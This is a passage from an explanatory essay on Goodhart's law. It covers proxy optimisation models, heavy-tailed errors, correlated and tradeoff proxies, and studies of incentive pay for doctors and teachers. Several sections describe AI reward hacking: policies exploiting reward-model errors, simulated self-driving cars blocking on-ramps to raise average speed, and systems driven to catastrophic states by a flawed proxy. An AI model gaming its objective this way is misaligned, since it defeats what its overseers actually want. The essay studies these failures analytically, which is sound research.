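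If we add up their well-being, this is an improvement of almost 5. Many people would disagree, because Ann's gain does nothing for Ben. For instance, someone who judges a society by its worst-off member will say that it has fallen from 3 to 0, and increasing the budget doesn't change this as long as Ann gets all of it. Balance is therefore easiest to defend when the omitted features are different people's well-being. A committed utilitarian can still accept the exchange, but must openly claim that one person's gain can outweigh another's ruin.

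Where the features are different kinds of value, Neth worries that "interdimensional tradeoffs" become bad at some point and that an optimiser keeps making them past that point. He cites *Dimensions of Value*, a 2024 paper by Brian Hedden and Daniel Muñoz, as related work on pluralism, the view that there is more than one basic kind of value.

If we treat happiness and beauty as separate dimensions, the raised-limit example has two steps. First, happiness rises from 3 to 10.96 while beauty stays at 3. The world is better in one dimension and no worse in the other, so we can approve of the change without a rate of exchange between happiness and beauty. Then beauty falls to 0 and happiness rises by a further 0.005. Whether this second change is an improvement depends entirely on the rate of exchange, and a pluralist may think that no correct rate exists. In that case Actual Balance can fail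 for a different reason. It requires the world without beauty to be *worse* than the status quo, but the pluralist can say only that the two are impossible to rank. The pluralist also can't say, however, that the extra happiness makes up for the lost beauty.

### Deciding the matter for a particular feature

The department's paper count omits time spent on forms, typesetting quality, teaching, and the significance of the papers.

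The forms are a burden that nobody would miss. Good typesetting is worth something, but the department could lose all of it and still be better off if it gained a few more good papers. It should be careful about reasoning this way too often, though, as the example of the twenty minor features shows.

To judge whether gains elsewhere can make up for a lost feature, we can ask how much those gains would be worth without it. Another hundred papers would be worth almost nothing if none of them were significant, so papers and significance are strong complements. Papers and teaching are closer to substitutes, because another hundred good papers would be worth about as much whether or not the department still taught anyone. More research could therefore in principle make up for the loss of teaching, even though teaching matters a great deal, but the gain is limited because staff have a fixed number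 of hours. If giving up all teaching would raise research output by a third, we have to judge whether that extra third is worth having no teaching at all.

People's everyday choices are a poor guide to these judgements. At (3, 3), trading 0.1 units of beauty for 0.1 units of happiness leaves the sum *x* + *y* at 6 and lowers the product *x* × *y* only from 9 to 8.99. An observer could watch many such exchanges without learning whether the person treats the two as substitutes or complements. At (10.97, 0), the sum is 10.97 and the product is 0, but hardly anyone has made choices there.

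Cases where a feature is already lost are more informative. A journal that will print anything for a fee is about as close as academia gets to publication without significance, and few researchers would say that the number of papers it prints makes up for their lack of significance.

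## Does the argument still hold if the proxy is correlated with the goal, or mentions everything?

The proxies so far have been subset proxies, which ignore some of the features that matter. Many real proxies are different. A transport planner who wants shorter journeys might maximise average speed, which is a correlated proxy because people usually get home sooner when traffic moves faster. A restaurant might count both meals served and customer satisfaction but weight them wrongly. If only those two features matter, its proxy has no unmentioned features, so line 1 of the argument has nothing to apply to.

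Neth points out that Theorem 1 can cover correlated proxies, because its proof doesn't use true utility. Suppose only happiness *x* matters, but someone maximises beauty *y* because the two usually rise together. With the budget 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20 and a start at (3, 3), beauty rises to 4.25 and happiness, which is the true utility here, falls to its minimum of 0. But the basic model has no probabilities, so it doesn't represent the correlation. Models that start from the correlation give more favourable results for some proxies.

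### Selecting for a high score

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the proxy as *M* = *G* + *ξ*, where *G* is the goal, treated as true utility, and *ξ* is the discrepancy between the proxy and the goal. Both *G* and *ξ* vary across the many options to choose from, such as research papers or strategic plans. Optimising means keeping only the options whose score *M* is above a threshold *m*, and then raising *m*.

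Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, distinguish four things that can happen as the threshold rises towards the highest possible score:

- **No Goodhart.** The proxy and the goal stay positively correlated among the remaining options, and the average goal approaches its maximum.
- **Benign.** The correlation shrinks to 0, but the average goal still approaches its maximum.
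- **Weak.** The average goal stays below some level that is short of its maximum.
- **Strong.** The average goal falls to its minimum.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang had earlier used "weak" for a correlation near 0 among the top scores and "strong" for a negative one. The two sets of definitions can classify the same case differently, as an example below shows.

### Light and heavy tails

Which of these happens depends largely on the *tail* of the discrepancy, meaning how quickly very high values become rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, call a distribution *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding *x* falls more slowly than *e*^(−*tx*) for every positive *t*, as *x* grows. Otherwise it is *light-tailed*. For example, people's wealth is heavy-tailed and their height is light-tailed.

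For example, suppose half of all papers are good (*G* = 1) and half are not (*G* = 0). A committee gives each paper a score of *G* + *ξ*, where the discrepancy *ξ* is independent of *G*. The table gives the share of good papers among those scoring above the threshold, for three distributions of *ξ*: a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, and a power law under which the probability of exceeding *x* is 1/*x*³ for *x* ≥ 1.

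| Threshold | Normal | Exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87% | 73% | 89% |
| 4 | 98% | 73% | 70% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73% | 58% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 73% | 51% |

To score above 100, a good paper needs a discrepancy above 99 and a bad one needs a discrepancy above 100. Under the power law, these are almost equally likely, so a very high score is almost no evidence of quality. Under the normal distribution, the extra unit makes the bad paper vastly less likely than the good one to score that high.

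With the power law, which is heavy-tailed, the committee ends up about where it started, with half of its papers good. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that if the discrepancy is independent of the goal and its tail is sufficiently heavier than the goal's, the average goal returns to what it was before any selection. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although the goal ends at its average, not its minimum. They also prove that if the discrepancy is independent and its tail is light enough, the average goal grows without limit, provided the goal has no upper limit.

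In Majka and El-Mhamdi's terms, the power law gives weak Goodhart, because the share of good papers stays below 100%. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's terms, it gives strong Goodhart, because score and quality are negatively correlated among papers that score above 10, where the bad ones average 15 and the good ones 14.5. This happens because bad papers need a larger discrepancy to pass the threshold, and under a power law, the average excess over a minimum discrepancy grows with that minimum.

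El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate how selective someone can be before the correlation fails. If the proxy has a correlation of 0.99 with the goal and the discrepancy between them follows a power law, they warn against selecting less than the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995. If the discrepancy is normally distributed instead, their rule of thumb for a correlation of 0.99 allows selection down to about the top 1 in 50 billion.

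### When everything is normal

The most favourable result for proxies concerns goals and discrepancies that are jointly normal. Let *a* be the variance of the goal, *b* the variance of the discrepancy and *c* their covariance, with both averages at 0. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that when the threshold *m* is high, the average goal among the remaining options is about

(*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*) × *m*.

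If the variances are 4 and 1 and the two are independent, this is 4/5 × *m*. So a threshold of 100 leaves options whose goal value averages about 80.

The 0.8 comes from the most likely way for an option to reach a score of 10. The probability density of a goal *g* with a discrepancy *ξ* is proportional to *e*^(−(*g*²/8 + *ξ*²/2)), so the likeliest combination is the one that minimises *g*²/8 + *ξ*²/2. This sum is 12.5 for a goal of 10 with no discrepancy and 50 for a goal of 0 with a discrepancy of 10. Its minimum is 10, at a goal of 8 and a discrepancy of 2. Large deviations become rare so quickly that a high score usually comes from both the goal and the discrepancy, and the goal contributes more because it varies more.

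Dependence between the goal and the discrepancy changes how fast the goal's average value grows as the threshold rises. With a covariance of 1, the average grows at only 0.71 times the rate of the threshold, because part of each high score comes from a discrepancy that rises with the goal. With a covariance of −1.5, it grows at 1.25 times the rate of the threshold, because a high score requires a goal value large enough to offset a discrepancy that tends to lower the score.

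This is benign Goodhart. In the independent case, the correlation between proxy and goal is 0.89 before selection but only about 0.045 among options that score above 100, because their scores all lie in a narrow range just above the threshold. The score no longer helps much to rank these options, but they are all very good. A correlation that disappears under optimisation therefore does not by itself show that optimisation did any harm.

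Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the goal varies more than the discrepancy, which guarantees that the proxy and the goal are positively correlated. The result needs only that positive correlation. If the discrepancy had 100 times the variance of the goal and the two were independent, the average goal would grow only 1/101 as fast as the threshold, but still without limit.

### When the discrepancy depends on the goal

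Majka and El-Mhamdi also give an example of strong Goodhart. The goal follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 and a minimum of 0. The discrepancy is heavy-tailed and is most likely to be large when the goal is near 0. In one version, when the goal has the value *G*, the probability that the discrepancy exceeds *x* is *e*^(−*G*(*x*⁴ − 1)) for *x* of at least 1.

This proxy looks excellent at first, with a correlation of 0.88 with the goal. But the average goal changes as follows when we raise the threshold:

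| Threshold | Average goal among remaining options |
|---|---|
| none | 1 |
| 5 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 5.6 |
| 15 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 0.02 |

At a threshold of 5, most of the remaining options have a high goal value. But the frequency of high goal values falls exponentially, while that of large discrepancies falls only as a power of *x*. By a threshold of 15, most of the options that pass do so because of a large discrepancy, and nearly all of these have a goal value close to 0. For very high thresholds, the average goal value is about 1/*m*⁴. Oddly, in this family of examples, a heavier tail would make the average fall more slowly, because large discrepancies would then also occur at somewhat higher goal values.

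El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an even worse case, in which the average value of the goal falls without limit as the proxy score rises. The discrepancy between proxy and goal averages 0 and has the same small variance at every value of the goal, but its tail is heavier where the goal is lower. Very high scores therefore come mostly from low values of the goal. Checking only the average size of the discrepancy would not reveal the problem.

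Light tails don't guarantee a good result either. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the goal is normal with a variance of 1. The discrepancy is normal with a variance of 4 when the goal is between −1 and 1, and 0 otherwise. Very high scores come almost entirely from options in that range, so the average goal cannot keep rising. Its limit should be 1, not the 0 given in the paper, because a normal discrepancy still favours the top of the range. Majka and El-Mhamdi therefore overstate their result when they write in their abstract that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when both tails are light. Their proof covers the jointly normal case.

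Kwa and colleagues looked for evidence of which case applies to AI systems by examining two open reward models, which are trained to predict how highly people would rate a language model's answers. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests that the errors are too. If the errors were also independent of quality, strong optimisation should have been safe, but earlier experiments had found that it lowers quality. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on quality, although they accept that a stronger search might have found heavy tails.

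A simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang has a dependence of this kind. An algorithm recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever they have already seen. Designers choose the algorithm using a measure that underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 random settings of the algorithm, the measure correlates with the goal at 0.8. The setting that scores highest on the measure, at 61,099, scores only 986 on the goal, while another setting scores 56,539 on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard such a simple simulation as compelling evidence about real systems.

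### What scarcity does to a correlation

When the discrepancy is independent of the goal, a high discrepancy doesn't reduce the goal. In the resource model it usually does, so a proxy can do well in the selection model and badly in the resource model.

The happiness and beauty example has the form *M* = *G* + *ξ*, where the proxy *M* is *x*, true utility *G* is *x* + *y*, and the discrepancy *ξ* is −*y*. If we pick feasible states uniformly at random, the correlation between the proxy and true utility is about 0.63. Among states with a happiness of 1, true utility averages 3.1. The average rises to 4.8 at a happiness of 3 and peaks at 5.1 when happiness is about 3.7. It then falls to 4.25 at maximum happiness, where beauty has to be 0.

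At most levels of happiness, there are enough resources for a happy world to be beautiful as well. Near the maximum there aren't, and the correlation between happiness and beauty breaks down. Neth replies to people who rely on correlations that features may be correlated before anyone optimises, but such correlations are fragile, and they disappear because optimising minimises unmentioned features. His explanation works only where the goal and the proxy compete for resources, so it doesn't cover every correlated proxy.

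Whether a proxy competes with what it leaves out may depend on what the optimiser can change. A dean who picks the highest-scoring papers from a pile already written doesn't make any paper less original. The selection model fits that case well, and if the errors are light-tailed and independent, the dean should be as selective as possible. But if the staff know the scoring rule before they start writing, they can spend less time on originality and more on whatever raises the score. The dean's rule has then changed the papers themselves, so the old correlation between proxy and goal is a poor guide to the new ones.

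Developers often limit how far training can move a language model from its original behaviour, so this allowance can be the scarce resource, rather than money or time. Kwa and colleagues describe a toy model in which improving answers and exploiting scoring errors both use up the allowance. Once scores are high, the system gains more by giving up quality and exploiting the errors more severely than by exploiting them less often. The researchers think quality probably ends up near its original level.

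### Comparing with ordinary behaviour

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses correlation to define reward hacking. The definition starts from a *base policy*, an ordinary way of behaving, such as the way people usually drive. A reward function is a correlated proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

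Requiring the proxy to be correlated with the true reward excludes cases that nobody would call hacking. If a designer maximised the negative of the true reward, the true reward would fall, but the designer never had a reasonable proxy. The comparison with the base policy also sets a clear threshold, since mediocre results don't count as hacking if they are at least as good as the base policy's. This is close to asking whether the end state is worse than the status quo, with the base policy as the status quo.

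Laidlaw and colleagues' main example is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true reward is the negative of total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. Under normal driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. When they optimised the proxy, the self-driving cars blocked the motorway's on-ramps. Traffic already on the motorway moved freely, while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

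A stopped car has a speed of 0 however long it waits. So once the cars on the ramp have stopped, how long they wait is in effect an unmentioned feature, even though average speed covers every car. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp permanently, so the flaw didn't show up in the correlation.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove how much a correlation can guarantee. Suppose the correlation is *r* and a new policy raises the proxy by *p* standard deviations. As long as the policy does nothing that the base policy never does, the true reward rises by at least

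(*p* − √((1 − *r*²) × *χ*²)) / *r*

standard deviations. Here *χ*² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy's situations and actions depart from those of the base policy. With *r* = 0.9 and *p* = 1, a departure of 1 guarantees a rise of at least 0.63. With a departure of 9 the formula gives −0.34, so the true reward might fall. The same correlation of 0.9 is good evidence about behaviour close to the ordinary and poor evidence about behaviour far from it.

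### Every feature, but the wrong weights

A proxy can also mention every feature that matters and still give the wrong answer. Suppose someone maximises 10*x* + *y* when true utility is *x* + *y*, where *x* is happiness and *y* is beauty. The optimiser divides the 20 units of resources in proportion to the weights, so happiness gets 18.2 units and beauty gets 1.8. The resulting level of happiness is about 4.18, and the level of beauty is about 0.86.

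| Proxy | End state | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| *x* + *y* | (3.32, 3.32) | 6.64 |
| 2*x* + *y* | (3.74, 2.74) | 6.47 |
| 4*x* + *y* | (4, 2) | 6 |
| 10*x* + *y* | (4.18, 0.86) | 5.05 |
| 19*x* + *y* | (4.25, 0) | 4.25 |
| *x* alone | (4.25, 0) | 4.25 |

Mentioning beauty in the proxy helps even when its weight is ten times too low: true utility ends at 5.05 instead of 4.25. Starting from (3, 3), where true utility is 6, maximising the proxy raises true utility if the proxy overvalues happiness by less than a factor of four. But if happiness has at least 19 times the weight of beauty, maximising the proxy leaves no beauty, so mentioning it makes no difference.

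Maximising a proxy with small errors is fairly safe if the errors are small in every feasible state. If the proxy is never wrong by more than 0.1, maximising it can lose at most 0.2 of true utility, because at worst the proxy overrates the chosen state by 0.1 and underrates the best state by 0.1. This guarantee is hard to check because the proxy must be nearly right in strange states as well as familiar ones.

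### How bad can a proxy be if it mentions everything?

Cross and colleagues study what they call *tradeoff proxies*. These are continuous and increase with every feature that increases true utility, but they may trade one feature against another at the wrong rate. A proxy is *η*-catastrophic if, in the limit of strong optimisation, expected true utility always ends at or below *η*.

Their theorem uses the *Pareto frontier*, the set of states from which no feasible change can raise one feature without lowering another. If the set of feasible states is bounded, an *η*-catastrophic tradeoff proxy exists if and only if some state on the frontier has a true utility of *η* or less. This is because, for any state on the frontier, some tradeoff proxy ranks it above all other feasible states.

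In the happiness and beauty example, the frontier is the curve where 2^*x* + 2^*y* = 20. True utility on this curve is lowest at its two ends, (4.25, 0) and (0, 4.25), where it is 4.25. So a proxy that mentions both features can do as badly as one that omits beauty, but no worse.

This holds more generally in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's resource model. When maximising a subset proxy settles on a state, that state uses the whole budget, so raising any feature means lowering another. The state is therefore on the frontier, and some tradeoff proxy also leads to it, so guaranteeing that a proxy mentions everything doesn't improve the worst case.

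Cross and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an AI system that runs a restaurant. It has accurate data on meals served and customer satisfaction, and its objective rises with both. With a fixed budget, it can buy better ingredients for fewer meals or cheaper ingredients for more. Some tradeoff proxy leads to the end of the frontier with the most meals and no satisfaction, so an owner who hoped for a compromise might not get one.

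A tradeoff proxy at least keeps the system on the frontier, so it won't both serve fewer meals and make them worse. It can bring true utility to the lowest feasible level only if there is a feasible state for which no other is better in every respect and no other is worse in every respect. Cross and colleagues draw a diamond-shaped set of feasible states with two such points, but call the situation "not terribly natural". It can't arise in the resource model if there is anything to divide, because lowering a feature only frees resources, so every state on the frontier has a feasible state that is worse.

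They prove similar results for proxies that agree with true utility in nearly all states. In one example, an AI system controls two switches at a railway junction where two trains are approaching. People give the four possible settings values of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last setting causes a crash. If a proxy agrees on the first three but gives the crash a value of 1, a system maximising it will choose the crash. If people consider no state perfect, a single error like this is always enough to cause the worst outcome. With 20 switches there would be over a million settings, and a proxy that was wrong about only one of them could still be catastrophic.

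If some states are perfect, a catastrophic proxy must be wrong about all of them and about at least one other state (provided true utility takes at least three different values). People who would be happy with many outcomes are therefore safer. But where states vary continuously, Cross and colleagues find that some catastrophic proxy passes any test that only limits how often the proxy is wrong by more than some tolerance, however strict the test is. They build one by adding a very narrow spike to the true utility function at the worst state. Random sampling will almost never land on the spike, but a strong enough optimiser will find it.

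These theorems all show that harmful proxies exist, but not that anyone is likely to build one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this. They call the spiked proxy "not particularly natural" and expect that the most natural proxies would be well aligned if the test were strict. To estimate the probability of a harmful proxy, we would need to know how likely training is to produce each proxy. Assuming that simpler proxies are more likely isn't enough, because the estimate could be almost anything depending on the language we use to measure simplicity.

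The happiness and beauty example has the same gap on a smaller scale. From (3, 3), a wrong weight makes the world worse only if it overvalues or undervalues happiness by more than a factor of four. If designers are never off by more than a factor of three, none of their proxies makes the world worse. If they can be off by up to a factor of 16 in either direction, with each doubling equally likely, half of their proxies do. A proxy that omits beauty makes the world worse whatever weight it gives to happiness.

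## What happens to unmeasured work when people are rewarded by measures?

The robot in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model aims only to raise the proxy, whereas people who are paid by a measure have other aims too. A teacher whose bonus depends on test scores wants the money but also free evenings, and may care about things that no test covers. To predict the bonus's effect, we therefore need to model the worker as well as the proxy.

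### A teacher with two tasks

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) modelled how rewarding measured work affects unmeasured work. One of their examples is a dispute about paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the narrow skills tested in exams, and thought a fixed wage would be better.

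In the main version of the model, a worker divides effort between a measured task and an unmeasured one, and how tiring the work is depends only on the total effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy working up to some limit and need extra pay only to go beyond it, whereas most earlier models assumed that all work is unpleasant.

Suppose a teacher is happy to work 8 hours a day, and that working *T* hours has a personal cost of (*T* − 8)²/2. On a fixed wage, the teacher works 8 hours and doesn't mind how the hours are divided, so the school can ask for 4 hours on tested skills and 4 on curiosity. Now the school adds a bonus for each hour on tested skills (in practice, for the scores those hours produce). An hour on curiosity is just as tiring but earns no bonus, so the teacher spends no time on it.

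| Bonus per tested hour | Hours on tested skills | Hours on curiosity | Value to the school if it is √(tested × curiosity) | Value to the school if the hours add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 8.1 | 0 | 0 | 8.1 |
| 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Even the smallest bonus makes the teacher stop teaching curiosity altogether, and a larger one only makes the teacher work longer hours. Whether this is bad depends on how the two kinds of teaching combine. If their value is the square root of the product of the hours spent on each, any bonus reduces it to zero, and the fixed wage is best. If their value is the sum of the hours, the school gains from the bonus. Even after subtracting the burden of the work on the teacher, a bonus of 1 leaves a total of 8.5, compared with 8 under the fixed wage.

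Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage is best for a job whose result is worth nothing without the unmeasured task. Their example is a builder whose courtesy and attention to detail the homeowner cannot measure. The assumption that the unmeasured task is indispensable has the same role as line 2 of the three-line argument, and the proof does not show that it holds for any particular task.

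A fixed wage also works only if people like some work. If the teacher disliked every hour, a fixed wage would produce no teaching of either kind. The fixed wage keeps curiosity above its minimum only because the teacher will work 8 hours without a bonus and spend some of them as the school asks.

### When the tasks are not interchangeable

The sudden fall to zero happens because the teacher can shift effort from one task to the other without finding the work any harder. Holmstrom and Milgrom also study workers for whom the tasks are less interchangeable. Effort on one task may make the other more tiring, as when both need the same hours of concentration. It may also make the other easier, as when preparing a good lesson on fractions helps a teacher start an open discussion about them.

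Let *m* be effort on the measured task and *n* effort on the unmeasured one, and let the teacher's personal cost be (*m*² + *n*²)/2 + *kmn* − *g*(*m* + *n*). Here *g* is how much the teacher enjoys the first bit of each task, and *k* is positive if the tasks compete and negative if they help each other. The table compares two cases with the same effort on the measured task, one with *k* = ½ and *g* = 6 and the other with *k* = −½ and *g* = 2.

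| Bonus per unit of measured effort | Measured effort | Unmeasured effort if the tasks compete | Unmeasured effort if they help each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 8 |

If the tasks compete, unmeasured effort now falls gradually as the bonus rises, and the teacher's enjoyment keeps it above zero until the bonus reaches 6. If the tasks are complementary, paying for one produces more of both. The factory manager who maximised output similarly had a reason to keep workers healthy.

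If the school can measure *m* perfectly, the best bonus is the value of a unit of measured effort minus *k* times the value of a unit of unmeasured effort. If both are worth 1, the best bonus is 0.5 when the tasks compete and 1.5 when they help each other. If the tasks compete and unmeasured effort is worth 3, the formula gives −0.5, which would mean fining teachers for good results. Teachers could easily avoid the fine by lowering their results, so in practice the school does best to pay no bonus.

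Holmstrom and Milgrom use the model to explain why firms rely less on incentive pay than simpler theories predict. For example, contracts for home remodelling seldom reward finishing on time, although delays are common, while contracts for commercial buildings often do. They argue that commercial buyers can specify and check quality, so builders can't save time by doing poor work. They concede that another explanation is plausible, since homeowners often change the design halfway through, which would cancel a clause about timing.

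Evidence of this kind shows which contracts people choose, but not what happens to unmeasured work under a contract that rewards measures. To find that out, researchers also have to record the unrewarded work.

### British family doctors

In 2004 the UK introduced the Quality and Outcomes Framework, which made up to 25% of family doctors' income depend on targets for the care of several chronic conditions. It had 76 clinical indicators and 70 others, covering a wide range partly to stop doctors from concentrating on too few things.

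Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues examined what happened to care that the scheme did not reward in *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities* (BMJ, 2011). They used the records of 653,500 patients at 148 practices in England to follow 42 activities, 23 of which the scheme rewarded. The activities included measurements, such as checking blood pressure, and prescribing. For each activity, they projected the trend from the three years ending in 2002–3 and compared it with the share of eligible patients who received the right care under the scheme.

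| Activities | Number | Difference from projection, year 1 | Difference from projection, year 3 | Change from year 1 to year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded measurement | 17 | +14.5 | +3.9 | +1.9 |
| Unrewarded measurement | 9 | +0.3 | −5.6 | +6.3 |
| Rewarded prescribing | 6 | +4.3 | +2.9 | +2.6 |
| Unrewarded prescribing | 10 | −0.9 | −1.7 | +1.2 |

All figures are percentage points. The first-year differences for unrewarded care are too small to distinguish from zero. By the third year, unrewarded care was below its projected level but still improving. For instance, doctors had recorded the blood glucose of 25% of patients with high blood pressure in 2000–1 and 78% in 2006–7, when the projection was 91%.

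So, with one exception, the unrewarded activities did not approach the minimum of 0% of patients. Doctors gave thyroid tests to only 1.1% of women over 50 with depression, but the rate had been just 1.4% four years before the scheme began, so the payments cannot have caused it to be so low.

The study also shows that "worse than the status quo" can be the wrong comparison when the status quo is changing. Unrewarded care was generally better in 2006–7 than before the scheme. It was worse only than the level projected from the earlier trend, so the size of the loss depends on that projection.

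The projections may have been too high. By the third year, six of the 23 rewarded activities were also significantly below their projections, and a lack of payment can't explain that. For example, the scheme rewarded recording the cholesterol of patients with heart disease, but the recording rate reached 89% instead of the projected 93%. Fast improvement from a low level has to slow down eventually. Doran and colleagues used a statistical transformation to allow for this, and found that their method predicted the last year before the scheme fairly well. But the scheme started everywhere at once, so there were no practices outside it to compare with.

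Another possible explanation is that doctors already cared more about the activities the scheme later rewarded. Doran (2011) pointed out in reply that the four activities with the highest rates in 2002–3 were not among those rewarded. He added that it would be an extraordinary coincidence if doctors had changed their priorities just when the payments began.

The payments also had a ceiling. A practice earned the maximum for an indicator once it had treated a large enough share of its patients, and most practices passed that point for most indicators in the first year. Raising the proxy further earned them nothing, and rewarded care stopped improving much, as one would expect. That makes it a little odd that unrewarded care fell behind mainly in the second and third years. Perhaps keeping rewarded care at its new level took continuing effort, or perhaps the projections became less accurate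 as they went further ahead.

It is harder to say whether patients were better off overall. If we give all 42 activities equal weight, the average difference from projection was about +6.3 points in the first year and only +0.4 in the third, so the later losses almost cancelled the gains. But the activities are not equally important. Five of the six largest gains were in recording whether patients smoked, and some doctors may have started writing down the answers to a question they already asked. One of the losses was in osteoporosis treatment, which reached 59% of patients instead of a projected 73%. The study did not examine patients' health, because no unrewarded health outcomes could be found to compare with the rewarded ones.

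### Kenyan schools

A randomised trial avoids the problem of projecting a trend. *Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) studied 100 primary schools in western Kenya. A charity chose 50 of them at random and, for two years, offered their teachers prizes if their pupils did well in the district exams. The prizes included suits, tea sets and bed linen, and were worth 21% to 43% of a typical month's salary.

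By the second year, schools in the scheme scored 0.22 standard deviations higher on the formula that decided the prizes. About two-thirds of this gain came from more pupils sitting the exams. To discourage schools from leaving out weak pupils, the formula gave anyone who missed a multiple-choice exam a score of 15. A pupil who guessed every answer would get about 25, so persuading a pupil to turn up raised the school's score even if the pupil had learned nothing. The number of pupils who dropped out of school did not change.

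The other third came from higher marks. Pupils in the scheme scored about 0.14 standard deviations higher than other pupils in the district exams, but about the same in a separate exam that earned no prizes. The district exams were multiple choice, and teachers had been holding extra sessions in which they told pupils not to leave blanks. The separate exam mostly asked pupils to write in their answers. However, the estimates are imprecise, and the difference between the two exams' results is not statistically significant.

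Unrewarded work stayed about the same. Teachers were absent about 20% of the time before the scheme and attended no more often during it. Pupils reported no extra homework, although 75% of the teachers interviewed said they had set more. Glewwe and colleagues saw no sign that the broader outcomes got worse, as they might have if teachers had taken time from ordinary lessons to prepare pupils for exams.

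This may be because, in the resource model, a rewarded feature can rise without lowering the others while some resources are idle. The Kenyan teachers had time to spare and held the extra sessions in evenings, at weekends and in holidays, so they could raise the rewarded scores without taking away anything their pupils already had. Teachers whose days were already full might have had to take something away.

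The pupils probably didn't gain much. Better exam technique may help a child win a place at secondary school, but if the number of places is fixed, another child loses one. Scores fell after the scheme ended, which J-PAL, a research centre that evaluates anti-poverty programmes, takes as a sign that the exam preparation added little or nothing to real learning. Glewwe and colleagues are more cautious, because so many pupils had left their sample by then that they could not rule out that all the gains lasted, or that none did.

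Glewwe and colleagues also describe a randomised trial in India, by Muralidharan and Sundararaman, with a more encouraging result. Paying teachers for higher test scores raised those scores. Pupils also did better in unrewarded subjects and on unfamiliar questions designed to test understanding, though attendance didn't improve there either. Some of the unfamiliar questions were multiple choice, so better exam technique may explain part of the gain. But if pupils who read better also learn more science, rewarding reading should help science too. In a report for the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, Winters (2008) found some evidence that pupils became better at science mainly because they had learned more mathematics and reading.

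### Chicago's tests

The stakes were higher in Chicago, which from 1996 put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached the national norm in reading. Staff at those schools could lose their jobs. Pupils in three grades had to pass tests in reading and mathematics or attend summer school, and those who failed again repeated the year. In 1997 about 20% of third-grade pupils had to repeat it.

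*Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (Jacob, 2002) followed individual pupils through Chicago's records. Their mathematics and reading scores rose sharply, by much more than earlier trends predicted and much more than in other large Midwestern cities. *High Stakes in Chicago*, a shorter account of the same research in Education Next, warns that many other things could have affected scores, including arriving immigrants and returning middle-class families. The comparisons with earlier trends and other cities make it less likely that such changes explain the whole rise.

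But there was no comparable jump in scores on a state exam that did not decide the future of schools or pupils. On the city's own mathematics test, pupils improved most in computation and number concepts, which the test emphasised, and little if at all in estimation, interpreting data and multi-step problems. In reading, the largest gains were on the questions at the end of the test, which suggests that pupils were trying harder or giving up later.

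Jacob says that teachers were "substituting away from low-stakes subjects like science and social studies". His evidence is that scores in those subjects rose more slowly than scores in mathematics and reading. This is consistent with teachers moving time to mathematics and reading, but science and social studies scores did not fall, let alone approach a minimum. If better reading helps pupils with science, it may also have hidden some of the effect of lost teaching time on science scores.

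Schools in Chicago and Kenya also changed who took the test, which did not require anyone to teach better. In Chicago, pupils in special education were mostly exempt from the standard reporting of results, and the share of pupils in special education or otherwise left out of testing rose substantially. In Kenya, where missing pupils lowered the score, schools instead got more pupils to take the test.

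Jacob leaves open whether the policy was good for pupils overall, because this depends on how much the tested skills are worth and how much other skills suffered. It also depends on whether repeating a year or moving into special education helped the children who did so. His later work suggests that the pattern is not limited to Chicago. In *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, he compared state tests with a national assessment and found considerable "test score inflation" in several states, meaning that scores rose faster on tests with high stakes than on tests without them.

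### How much can such studies tell us about the end state?

Line 1 of the argument is about the long run, but these schemes were new when they were studied. The Kenyan trial lasted two years, Doran and colleagues looked at three years of payments, and Jacob followed pupils for up to four. The effects were also changing over time. In Kenya, the gain on the prize formula grew from 0.13 standard deviations in the first year to 0.22 in the second, as teachers learned how the scheme worked. In the UK, unrewarded care followed its earlier trend in the first year but was below it by the third. Longer studies might find larger losses, although unrewarded care in the UK was still improving when the study ended.

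None of these workers was trying to maximise a measure at the expense of everything else. Teachers and doctors wanted rewards, but they would put only limited effort into earning a tea set or a target payment, and many also wanted their pupils or patients to do well. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model allows for such workers, and in the version where tasks compete only partly, it predicts that modest rewards will reduce unmeasured work without eliminating it. The British results look closest to this prediction. John and colleagues call proxy failure an inherent risk in goal-directed systems. These results support calling it a risk rather than a certainty, since the Indian pupils gained in subjects that earned no reward.

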